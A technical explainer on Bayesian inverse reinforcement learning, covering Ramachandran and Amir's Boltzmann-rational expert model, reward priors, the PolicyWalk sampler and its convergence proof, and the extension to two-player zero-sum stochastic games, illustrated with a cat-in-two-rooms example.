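# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and its extension to two-player zero-sum games

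## Background on rewards, inverse inference and zero-sum games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer who knows how the agent's environment works watches the agent act, then looks for a reward function under which the behaviour would be a sensible way of collecting reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, or to each pair of state and action. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describe the aim as modelling another agent's preferences without specifying them by hand.

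Many reward functions usually fit the same observed behaviour. Bayesian IRL therefore starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, the prior, and uses the behaviour to update it to a posterior distribution. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the method for a single agent in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Beling, Cogill and Lin extended it in 2013 to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) developed the extension in more detail in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*. They point out that almost all earlier IRL methods had assumed that nobody else in the environment was adapting to the agent.

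### A single agent's decisions

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Ramachandran and Amir leave the reward function R out of this definition and call an MDP combined with R a Markov decision *problem*. This distinction is useful here because the observer in IRL typically knows the process but not the reward.

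Suppose a cat is in a house with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. At each step, the cat either stays where it is or moves to the other room, and moves always succeed. Each step it spends in the kitchen brings a reward of 1, and each step in the hall brings 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy, such as "cross if in the hall, stay if in the kitchen", depends only on the current state. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward is worth 0.9 of its immediate value if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A cat that stays in the kitchen forever therefore collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

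That sum is the value of the kitchen under the policy. In general the value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows policy π. Nobody has to add up infinite series to find it, since the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. This is the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

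For the hall it gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

To compare actions one needs a slightly finer quantity. The optimal Q-value, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys a Bellman equation of its own, in which the agent picks the best action at the next state:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

In the hall, crossing is worth 9 and staying for one more step is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In the kitchen, staying is worth 10 and crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in each state, so the cat should cross from the hall and then stay in the kitchen. One wrong move in either room lowers the cat's discounted return by 0.9 if it acts optimally afterwards.

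The second equation can also be solved for the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q*(s, a). For crossing out of the kitchen, this gives 9.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 1. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards on states and actions correspond one to one with optimal Q-values, but that computing the reward from Q* is much easier than computing Q* from the reward. The first takes one subtraction per state and action, while the second requires solving the whole planning problem.

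### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that optimises it. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem for machine learning. As Ramachandran and Amir state it, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given a model of the environment and measurements of the agent's sensory inputs and of its behaviour over time in varied circumstances.

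Control theorists studied this kind of problem earlier. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked which performance indices would make a given control law (the engineer's counterpart of a policy) optimal. He called this the inverse problem of optimal control theory and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Bajgar and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, though the two research communities have stayed somewhat separate and use different methods.

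Kalman asked for all the performance indices, while Russell's statement asks for a single reward function, even though several may explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

The cat shows how bad it is. Suppose the observer knows the whole policy (cross from the hall, stay in the kitchen) and knows for certain that it is optimal. Which rewards are possible? Under this policy the kitchen is worth R(kitchen)/(1 − γ), and the hall is worth R(hall) plus γ times that. The policy is optimal exactly when the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall, and a line of algebra reduces this condition to

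R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall)

Nothing else about the reward follows from this condition. The cat may love the kitchen and be neutral about the hall, or hate the hall and be neutral about the kitchen, and the reward for the kitchen may be 1 or 1,000. The condition also allows a reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal because every policy earns zero. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any behavior in any MDP.

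Even without the all-zero reward, several plausible rewards can explain the same behavior, as Ramachandran and Amir's example with four states, s0 to s3, is meant to show. The agent's optimal action in s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, to s2 with probability 0.3 and to s3 with probability 0.3; all other actions are deterministic. The agent keeps returning to s1, which could mean that s1 has a high reward. But a high reward at s2 or s3 would also explain this behavior, since the agent has a 0.3 chance of reaching each of them from s1.

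Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal (the feasible reward set). They then gave three algorithms: one for small state spaces where the reward is a table of numbers, one for large or infinite state spaces where it is a weighted sum of features, and one for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In all three, the main difficulty was the large size of the feasible set, which they call degeneracy. They addressed it by preferring rewards that separate the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible, which turns the search into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

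This does get rid of the all-zero reward, under which no policy beats any other. But in the cat's house, the gap between the right action and the wrong one is 0.9 × (R(kitchen) − R(hall)), which grows without limit as the rewards grow, so the rule needs a cap on their size. With a cap of 1 in either direction, it selects +1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall. The hall's negative reward comes from the rule, since nothing the cat did is evidence that it dislikes the hall.

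### Bayes' rule for rewards

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and weighs them. Write D for the observed behaviour, a list of states and the actions the agent took in them, and r for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule is then

p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

Here p(r) is the prior, p(r | D) is the posterior, and p(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if r were the true reward. The denominator is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all candidate rewards, and it only makes the posterior sum to one. The probability of a recorded history also includes chance events in the environment, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that these cancel because their probability is the same under every candidate reward.

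The likelihood is the only component that the MDP does not specify. It requires a model of how the agent chooses actions given a reward, and most disagreements in this field are about that model. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q* value, while Lin and colleagues assume that both players play exactly optimally.

As a rough model, suppose the observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses about the cat: it likes the kitchen, it likes the hall, or it does not care. Suppose a kitchen-loving cat in the hall crosses with probability 0.8, a hall-loving one with probability 0.2, and an indifferent one with probability 0.5. The observer finds the cat in the hall and sees it cross. The posterior probabilities are now 0.53, 0.13 and 0.33. If the same thing happens twice more, and the cat's choice depends only on the room it is in, the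 likelihoods multiply and the posterior moves to 0.79, 0.01 and 0.19.

The all-zero reward (indifference) became less probable here without a rule to exclude it. Three crossings out of three would be down to chance under that hypothesis, but they are close to what one would expect under the first.

But some of the ambiguity remains however long the observer watches. If one hypothesis gives the cat rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, and another gives it 6 and 5, the second adds 5 at every step whatever the cat does. Every Q-value is then 50 higher, and the differences between actions are the same. Any model of behaviour that depends only on those differences gives the two hypotheses equal likelihoods, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the prior ratio. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the underdetermination that Russell noticed in the prior, which the observer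 at least has to state.

Ramachandran and Amir separate two uses of IRL. In reward learning, the reward itself is of interest, as in studies of animal learning, or in poker, where a program could do better against a weak human opponent by learning that player's fondness for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the observer wants to do the task as well as the expert does. The observer could copy the expert's policy directly, but a reward function is generally a more compact description of the task, and it can be used to compute a new policy when the environment changes. Both uses suffer if the observer settles on a single wrong reward. A cat-sitter deciding whether to heat the hall would like to know whether the cat loves the kitchen or hates the hall, but a point estimate picks one explanation without indicating that the other is possible. Bajgar and colleagues argue that with a posterior,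 the learner can choose a policy that does tolerably well under all the plausible rewards, or ask for another demonstration where the uncertainty is greatest.

Stuart Russell's own reason is more ambitious. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he writes that AI has so far worked within a "standard model", in which people build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. He expects this to become untenable in the real world, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he considers this uncertainty, and the resulting coupling between machine and human, crucial. A machine can treat a person's objection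 to what it is doing as evidence about its objective only if it is unsure what that objective is. Bajgar and colleagues see apprenticeship learning through Bayesian IRL as a way to apply these principles, with the prior as the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations as the behaviour. The match is good, but uncertainty alone is not enough, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a reward function whose prior probability is zero. A machine whose prior leaves out what people actually want will therefore grow confident about something else.

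### Zero-sum games

In a two-player game, an agent's best action depends on what the other player does, so a policy can be optimal only relative to the other player's policy. Game theory replaces the optimal policy with an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

The simplest case is a zero-sum matrix game. Two players choose at the same moment, player 1 a row and player 2 a column of a payoff matrix A. The entry where they meet is what player 1 receives and player 2 pays. In matching pennies each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Even wins a penny if the coins match, and Odd wins one if they differ. The payoffs to Even are:

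| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1 | +1 |

If Odd can foresee Even's choice, Even loses. Even can avoid a sure loss with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If Even shows heads with probability p, Even's expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The smaller of these is largest at p = ½, where both are zero. Odd can likewise hold Even's expected payoff to zero by tossing a fair coin.

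So what Even can secure and what Odd can concede at most are the same number. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In symbols, with p and q for the players' mixed strategies, the minimax theorem is

max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq

The common number V is the value of the game. A pair (p, q) that attains it is a minimax pair, which in zero-sum games is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues use a form of the theorem that makes equilibrium easy to check. The pair (p, q) is an equilibrium with value V if and only if p earns player 1 at least V against every column and q limits player 1 to at most V in every row.

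Equilibrium strategies can mislead anyone trying to infer rewards from play. If the stake on two heads rises from 1 to 7, so that Odd then pays Even seven pennies, and the other payoffs stay the same, Even's equilibrium strategy is to show heads only one time in five, and the game is worth 0.6 to Even. An observer who assumed that players choose more often what they like more would conclude that Even now likes heads less. In ordinary matching pennies, an observer cannot tell from the play alone which player wants the coins to match. By the check just given, tossing fair coins is an equilibrium for every matrix that has one number for matches and another for mismatches, whichever is larger.

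A zero-sum stochastic game joins such matrix games together over time. In the model that Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, sets out, there are finitely many states, each with its own payoff matrix. Both players know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously; player 1 receives the payoff and player 2 loses it; then chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on both actions. The players therefore compete for position as well as for the immediate payoff. Lin and colleagues call the pair of policies, one for each player, a bipolicy π. For each state it has a value V_π(s) to player 1, and for each state and pair of actions a Q-value:

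Q_π(s, a¹, a²) = r(s, a¹, a²) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a¹, a²) V_π(s′)

For a fixed state s, these Q-values form a matrix with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. It resembles the payoff matrix of a one-shot game, except that each entry also includes expected future rewards.

Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, in what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's theorem is that some stationary bipolicy satisfies

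V_π(s) = value(Q_π(s)) for every state s

where value(·) is the minimax value of a matrix game. Such a bipolicy is a minimax bipolicy. Each player can treat the present state as a single matrix game and play it optimally, with no need to remember how the game got there.

Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, follows the original formulation, which keeps the expected total finite by giving every round some positive probability of being the last, rather than by using a discount factor. (A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance that the game ends after each round.) The proof starts with any guesses at the values of the states, puts them into the matrices as the worth of the future, solves each matrix game, and takes the results as new guesses. Changing the entries of a matrix by at most some amount changes its minimax value by no more than that amount,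 and the future enters with a weight below one. Each repetition therefore brings any two different sets of guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating the step must then lead to the same values from any starting point, so the values are unique, although the strategies that attain them need not be.

One of Renault's examples is essentially matching pennies with possible further rounds. Let Odd be player 1. If the coins differ, Odd receives 1 now and in every later round. If both show tails, Odd receives nothing now or later. If both show heads, Odd receives nothing this round and they play again. With γ = 0.75, winning is worth 1 + 0.75 + … = 4. Let v be the value of the game to Odd. In the payoff matrix, two heads are worth 0.75v, each mismatch is worth 4, and two tails are worth 0. The only v equal to the value of this matrix is 8/3, and at equilibrium both players show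 heads with probability 2/3. (Renault's formula gives 2/3 for the value of the same game, because he multiplies payoffs by λ = 1 − γ, here 0.25.) If the game were played only once, both players would show heads with probability 1/2. They show heads more often here because two heads give Odd the chance of another round, which is worth something to Odd.

The Markov decision process is the special case in which player 2 has only one action. Each matrix then has a single column, its minimax value is the largest entry, and Shapley's equation becomes Bellman's. Renault concludes that a lone agent never needs to randomise, because some optimal policy takes one action in each state. Showing heads half the time can be perfect play for Even, but a lone cat that crosses from the hall on some days and stays on others is either indifferent between the two or making mistakes.

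## An expert who errs at random and a posterior over rewards

To learn from an agent that makes mistakes, an observer has to decide how likely each mistake is. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent, called the expert, errs at random and makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. They also assume that the expert's reward depends only on the state and that its absolute value never exceeds R_max. They leave actions out of the reward because an observer usually knows little about the value of individual actions, and because a reward with more parameters could overfit the data.

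### The Boltzmann-rational expert

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, so it does not, for example, try out bad actions to explore. They also assume that it follows a stationary policy. An agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning meets both assumptions if it has finished learning.

The larger Q*(s, a) is, the likelier the expert should be to choose a in state s. Ramachandran and Amir make the probability proportional to exp(βQ*). Since the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one, this means

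P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s, a′, R))

An expert who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β (α in Ramachandran and Amir's paper) represents the observer's confidence in the expert. If one action is better than another by 0.9, the odds that the expert chooses it over the other are exp(0.9β) to 1, or about six to one when β = 2. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the two extremes, completely random choices at β = 0 and an optimal policy as β goes to infinity. Ramachandran and Amir choose the exponential form because it fits their assumptions and is easy to work with; they do not derive it from anything deeper.

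For a record D of n observations, the likelihood is the product of the n probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

The product is right only if the expert makes a fresh random choice each time. Ramachandran and Amir justify it by the expert's stationary policy, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a cat likes the kitchen but always stays in the hall out of habit. Its policy is stationary, yet ten failures to cross are no more informative than one, and the product wrongly treats them as ten separate errors.

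Bajgar and colleagues still called this likelihood the standard model in August 2026. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the stationary policy and replaces the true Q-values in the exponent with the agent's current estimates. The sum of the errors in those estimates must grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average error shrinks to zero.

Suppose the expert makes one decision, to go left or right. It arrives one step later, collects any reward there, and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9 and β is 2. The observer considers four reward functions equally likely: a reward of 1 on the left only, on the right only, on both sides or on neither. If the reward is on the left only, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0, so the expert goes left with probability exp(1.8)/(exp(1.8) + 1), or about 0.86.

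| Reward of 1 on | Probability of going left | Prior | After one "left" | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left only | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| right only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| both sides | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| neither side | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The last two rows will stay equal no matter how long the observer watches, just as the observer of the cat could never tell rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 6 and 5. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two sets of action values produce the same Boltzmann choices if and only if they differ by a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that other changes to the reward, such as the shaping discussed in a later section, also leave the choices unchanged.

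### Choosing a prior

By default, Ramachandran and Amir give the rewards of different states independent and identical priors, on the principle that an observer with no other information should assume as little structure as possible. For an observer who knows nothing, they suggest a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max in each state.

They suggest that an observer who does not want to specify R_max could try P(R) = 1 for every reward vector. This is not a probability distribution, because its integral is infinite, and neither is the resulting posterior. Adding the same number to every state's reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the posterior is constant along an infinite line. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, reject the constant prior for a similar reason. The rewards that fit a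 given policy form an unbounded set, and an average over that set diverges.

Many real problems have a negligible reward in most states. For these, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) for a reward of r, or a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). Both peak at zero, but the Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it favours a few large rewards over many moderate ones.

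A prior that favors sparse rewards can outweigh several observations. Suppose, in the left-or-right example, that each side independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The prior probabilities are then 0.81 for "neither", 0.09 each for "left only" and "right only", and 0.01 for "both". After three lefts, "neither" has a probability of 0.63 and "left only" has 0.36. It takes two more lefts for "left only" to become more likely than "neither".

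In a planning problem, we expect most states to have low rewards and a few, the goals, to have high ones. Ramachandran and Amir model this with a Beta density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/R_max. This density is concentrated at both ends of the range, but it is symmetric, so high rewards are as common as low ones. A Beta density with two different exponents would match their description better.

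The remaining prior in the 2007 paper links the rewards of neighbouring states. In an adventure game, a state might be a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Such states often have similar rewards, because once the player has picked up the treasure, for instance, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes interacting magnets:

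P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. (With the minus signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.)

All these priors describe a single reward function. To handle trajectories that may come from experts with different goals, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process prior, under which each trajectory either shares the reward function of some earlier trajectory or gets a new one, so the observer doesn't have to fix the number of goals in advance. It still models the experts as Boltzmann-rational.

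A uniform prior over rewards can rule out some policies, even when it is meant to express no knowledge. In the cat's house from the previous section, the policy "cross from the hall, stay in the kitchen" is optimal whenever the kitchen has the higher reward, and the opposite policy is optimal whenever the hall does. Under a uniform prior, each is optimal with probability one half. "Always stay" and "always cross" are optimal only if the two rooms have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero, so the prior rules out half of the possible policies for an optimal cat.

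Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of bias also arises when rewards depend on states and actions, for both Boltzmann-rational and optimal experts. They replace the uniform prior over a cube of rewards with a uniform prior over the rewards for which the value of each state, and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, stay within fixed bounds. All the policies they consider then get equal prior weight. But this prior depends on the environment, so the same expert would get a different prior in a different house. Lazzati and Metelli concede that this looks odd, and say that they use the prior as a mathematical tool rather than as a belief about how experts get their rewards.

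### Acting on the mean reward

If the observer has to report one reward function, the best choice depends on how error is measured. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean or median to the MAP estimate, the single most probable reward function, because the posterior often has several peaks.

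For apprenticeship learning, the observer needs a policy. The natural measure of a policy π is how much value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward:

L(R, π) = ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖

Here V*(R) and V^π(R) are lists of values, one for each state, and the bars stand for a measure of a list's size, such as the sum of its entries. The true reward is unknown, so the observer wants the policy with the smallest average loss over the posterior. Trying every policy against every plausible reward would be impractical, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that the observer only needs to compute the posterior mean reward and solve one ordinary planning problem with it.

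The proof rests on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. In vector form, the Bellman equation for π is V^π = R + γT^πV^π, where the matrix T^π holds the transition probabilities under π. Solving for the values gives

V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

The matrix on the right does not depend on R. Taking the average of V^π over the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing V^π for the average reward:

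E[V^π(s, R)] = V^π(s, E[R])

Summing the losses over all states and averaging over the posterior gives Σ_s E[V*(s, R)] − Σ_s V^π(s, E[R]). The first sum does not depend on the learner's policy π. The optimal policy for E[R] maximises V^π(s, E[R]) in every state at once, so it maximises the second sum and minimises the expected loss.

After the expert goes left three times in the example, the mean reward is 0.86 for the left side and 0.14 for the right, so the learner should go left. Going left loses 0.9 if the truth is "right only", but its expected loss is 0.003, compared with 0.64 for going right.

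Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm, including the Euclidean length of the list of losses, but their proof only covers the plain sum. For other norms the theorem can fail. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the learner must choose between actions x and y in each of two unconnected states, A and B. Under the first reward function, x is better by 1 in A and by 0.9 in B. Under the second, y is better by 0.9 in A and by 1 in B. The mean reward favours x in A and y in B. This policy loses 0.9 in exactly one state under either reward function, so its Euclidean loss is always 0.9. Choosing x in both states has a Euclidean loss of 0 under the first reward function and 1.35 under the second, for an average of 0.67. With the plain sum, the mean-reward policy does have the lower expected loss, 0.9 compared with 0.95.

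Ramachandran and Amir left open how well the method would do if the learner's environment worked differently from the expert's. Linearity helps here too, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward whatever the transition probabilities are. Lazzati and Metelli show that planning with the mean reward still minimises the average loss from the learner's starting state in a new environment, even when a budget limits what the learner may do. With their own prior they can even write the mean down without sampling. For a Boltzmann-rational expert whose policy is fully known and reaches every state, it is, up to rescaling,

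r(s, a) = log [π(a | s) / max_a′ π(a′ | s)]

In the left-or-right example, the formula gives 0 for going left and log(0.14/0.86) = −1.8 for going right. The learner therefore gets more reward for doing what the expert did. When Lazzati and Metelli moved a learner to a grid world where the arrow actions worked in reverse, the learner tried to repeat the expert's actions as far as possible. This is a reasonable default when the expert's policy is the only information available.

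In 2011 Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the posterior mean includes rewards that conflict with the observed behaviour, so it can conflict with that behaviour itself. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so with γ = 0.9 the expert should always try to move right. The observer sees it do so in every state and already knows the three middle rewards. For the end rewards, the observer has Gaussian priors centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1, truncated to between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still chooses the jump in the leftmost state, and with uniform priors it does so in the two leftmost states.

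The example does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the average loss over a posterior that still allows for the expert having made a mistake. Cutting the two Gaussians off at 0 and 1 also makes the priors less accurate. It moves their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the observer initially believes that the two ends are almost equally rewarding, and the observed moves do not overcome that belief. A learner that minimises expected loss can therefore contradict the expert in states where the evidence is weak and the prior is wrong.

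### PolicyWalk

Even with a uniform prior, the posterior mean has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir therefore estimate it by averaging samples from the posterior, which they generate with a geometric random walk. *Geometric Random Walks* (Vempala, 2005) describes such a walk as moving at each step to a nearby point chosen according to a distribution that depends only on the current point. Here each point is a reward function, represented as a list of numbers with one entry per state, and the walk moves on a grid of these points with spacing δ.

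A plain version of the walk would propose a neighbouring reward function and compare its posterior probability with that of the current one. It would always accept a more probable proposal, and would accept a less probable one with probability equal to the proposal's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule uses only ratios, so it doesn't require computing the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule.

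The trouble is that each comparison needs Q* for the proposed reward, and finding Q* means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves most of this work by carrying the optimal policy along:

1. Start at a random reward function R on the grid, and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy until no single change of action helps.
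2. Pick a neighbour R̃ of R at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃. For a fixed policy they are linear in the reward, so this is cheap.
4. If no action now beats the one that π takes, π is still optimal and its Q-values are the Q* of R̃. If some action does, run policy iteration again, starting from π. The new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds are enough.
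5. Move to R̃, together with its optimal policy, with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}. Otherwise stay at R. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the expert in the left-or-right example has gone left three times, but the two rewards can now be any numbers in some range, with a uniform prior. The walk's current rewards are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, and the proposal raises the reward for right to 0.4. Going left is still optimal, so no new planning is needed. The probability of going left falls from 0.589 to 0.545, so the ratio of the posteriors is (0.545/0.589)³, or 0.79, which is the probability that the walk accepts the proposal.

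### How quickly PolicyWalk converges

The samples are useful only once the walk's position no longer depends on where it started, which could take very long. If the posterior has two regions of high probability separated by a region of very low probability, a walk that starts in one of the high regions may stay there for millions of steps. Ramachandran and Amir prove that under certain conditions the walk "mixes" rapidly, meaning that the number of steps it needs to get close to the posterior grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With N states, a uniform prior and R_max shrinking in proportion to 1/N, they show that PolicyWalk gets within error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

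They rely on Applegate and Kannan's 1993 result for walks on a cube. Let f be the logarithm of the density to be sampled, and let d be half the width of the cube. Suppose that the slope of f is at most a, and that between any two points f falls at most b below the straight line joining its values there. Then the walk mixes in O(N²d²a²e^{2b} log(1/ε)) steps. This bound grows exponentially with b, so b matters far more than the other quantities.

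Ramachandran and Amir take f to be β times the sum of the observed Q*-values. Since Q* lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), they find that b is at most 2βN·R_max/(1 − γ). If R_max is proportional to 1/N, the N cancels and b is a constant. The slope a is of order N and d is of order 1/N, so these two factors cancel, leaving N².

This f lacks the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The 2007 paper gathers all the denominators into one constant, which its proof then ignores. But each denominator contains the Q*-values of all the actions in a state, so it changes with the reward, and leaving it out changes the posterior. In the left-or-right example, "both" would get the same weight as "left only", because going left is worth 0.9 under either. After three lefts the posterior would be 0.498 for "left only", 0.498 for "both" and 0.002 for each of the other two. The observer would be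 nearly certain of a reward on the left but would still know nothing about the right, and "neither" would be nearly ruled out although it predicts the same behaviour as "both". Choi and Kim include the denominator in the likelihood.

The theorem still holds after the correction. With the denominators restored, the logarithm of each observed probability varies by at most 4βR_max/(1 − γ) over the cube. The bound on b doubles but remains constant as N grows.

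This repair also shows that the proof requires little of the posterior. If a function varies by at most b over the whole cube, it cannot dip more than b below the straight line between any two points, whatever its shape. Choi and Kim proved that Q* is a convex function of the reward, so the f in the original proof does dip between points in the way that slows a random walk. The proof works only because the rewards are tiny, which makes f nearly flat.

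Ramachandran and Amir reply that small rewards are not really a restriction, since multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy. That is true of planning, but the likelihood depends on the rewards only through βQ*, so dividing all the rewards by 100 changes it in the same way as dividing β by 100. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes the same trade-off in research on how travellers choose routes, where observers cannot tell a rescaled reward from a matching change in the amount of noise.

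Suppose the left-or-right choice is part of a problem with 100 states, and the rewards shrink from 1 to 0.01 while β stays at 2. An expert who likes only the left then goes left with probability 0.5045 instead of 0.86. Observing three lefts raises the probability of "left only" from 0.25 to just 0.257, instead of to 0.71. Scaling up the mean reward afterwards does not recover the lost evidence. To still describe the original expert, the observer would have to raise β to 200. In general, β would have to grow in proportion to N, which would make b grow in proportion to N and the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially.

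The proof also assumes one observation per state. In general, b grows with the number of observations, so more data make the guarantee worse. Even in the favourable case, with β = 2, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, b is 40 and the constant factor e^{2b} is about 5 × 10³⁴.

So the theorem guarantees rapid mixing only for experts whose choices become closer to random as the problem grows. The theorem gives an upper bound on mixing time, so PolicyWalk may mix much faster in practice, though *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a later sampler that scales better.

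### Testing the method

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and true rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. They simulated two kinds of expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and they stopped the learning when the policy was reasonably close to optimal. The other maximised its expected reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than it needed to plan properly. Neither expert chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, so the experiment also tests how well the method works when its model of the expert's mistakes is somewhat wrong.

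They inferred rewards from each expert's trajectories, both with PolicyWalk, using a uniform prior, and with Ng and Russell's algorithm. They measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the value that the learned policy lost under the true reward, summed over states. They report substantial improvements over Ng and Russell on both measures, but give the results only as curves. The lower policy loss is the more informative result, because the distance between rewards depends partly on their overall level and scale. An algorithm that happens to choose a suitable scale will do better on distance even if it has learned nothing more about what the expert wants.

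They also checked the posterior itself on a problem with 16 states. They generated many reward functions and kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory. They then plotted the rewards of two states against each other, once for these functions and once for the samples from PolicyWalk. The two plots looked very similar, which is encouraging, but this was a comparison by eye of two rewards in one small problem.

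The last experiment tested the Ising prior. Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The player looks for treasure and has to avoid guards and traps. The rewards inferred with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true rewards than those inferred with the uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior assumes that changing one fact about a state usually changes its reward little. This was true of the games, so the prior supplied information that can substitute for behaviour the observer has not seen.

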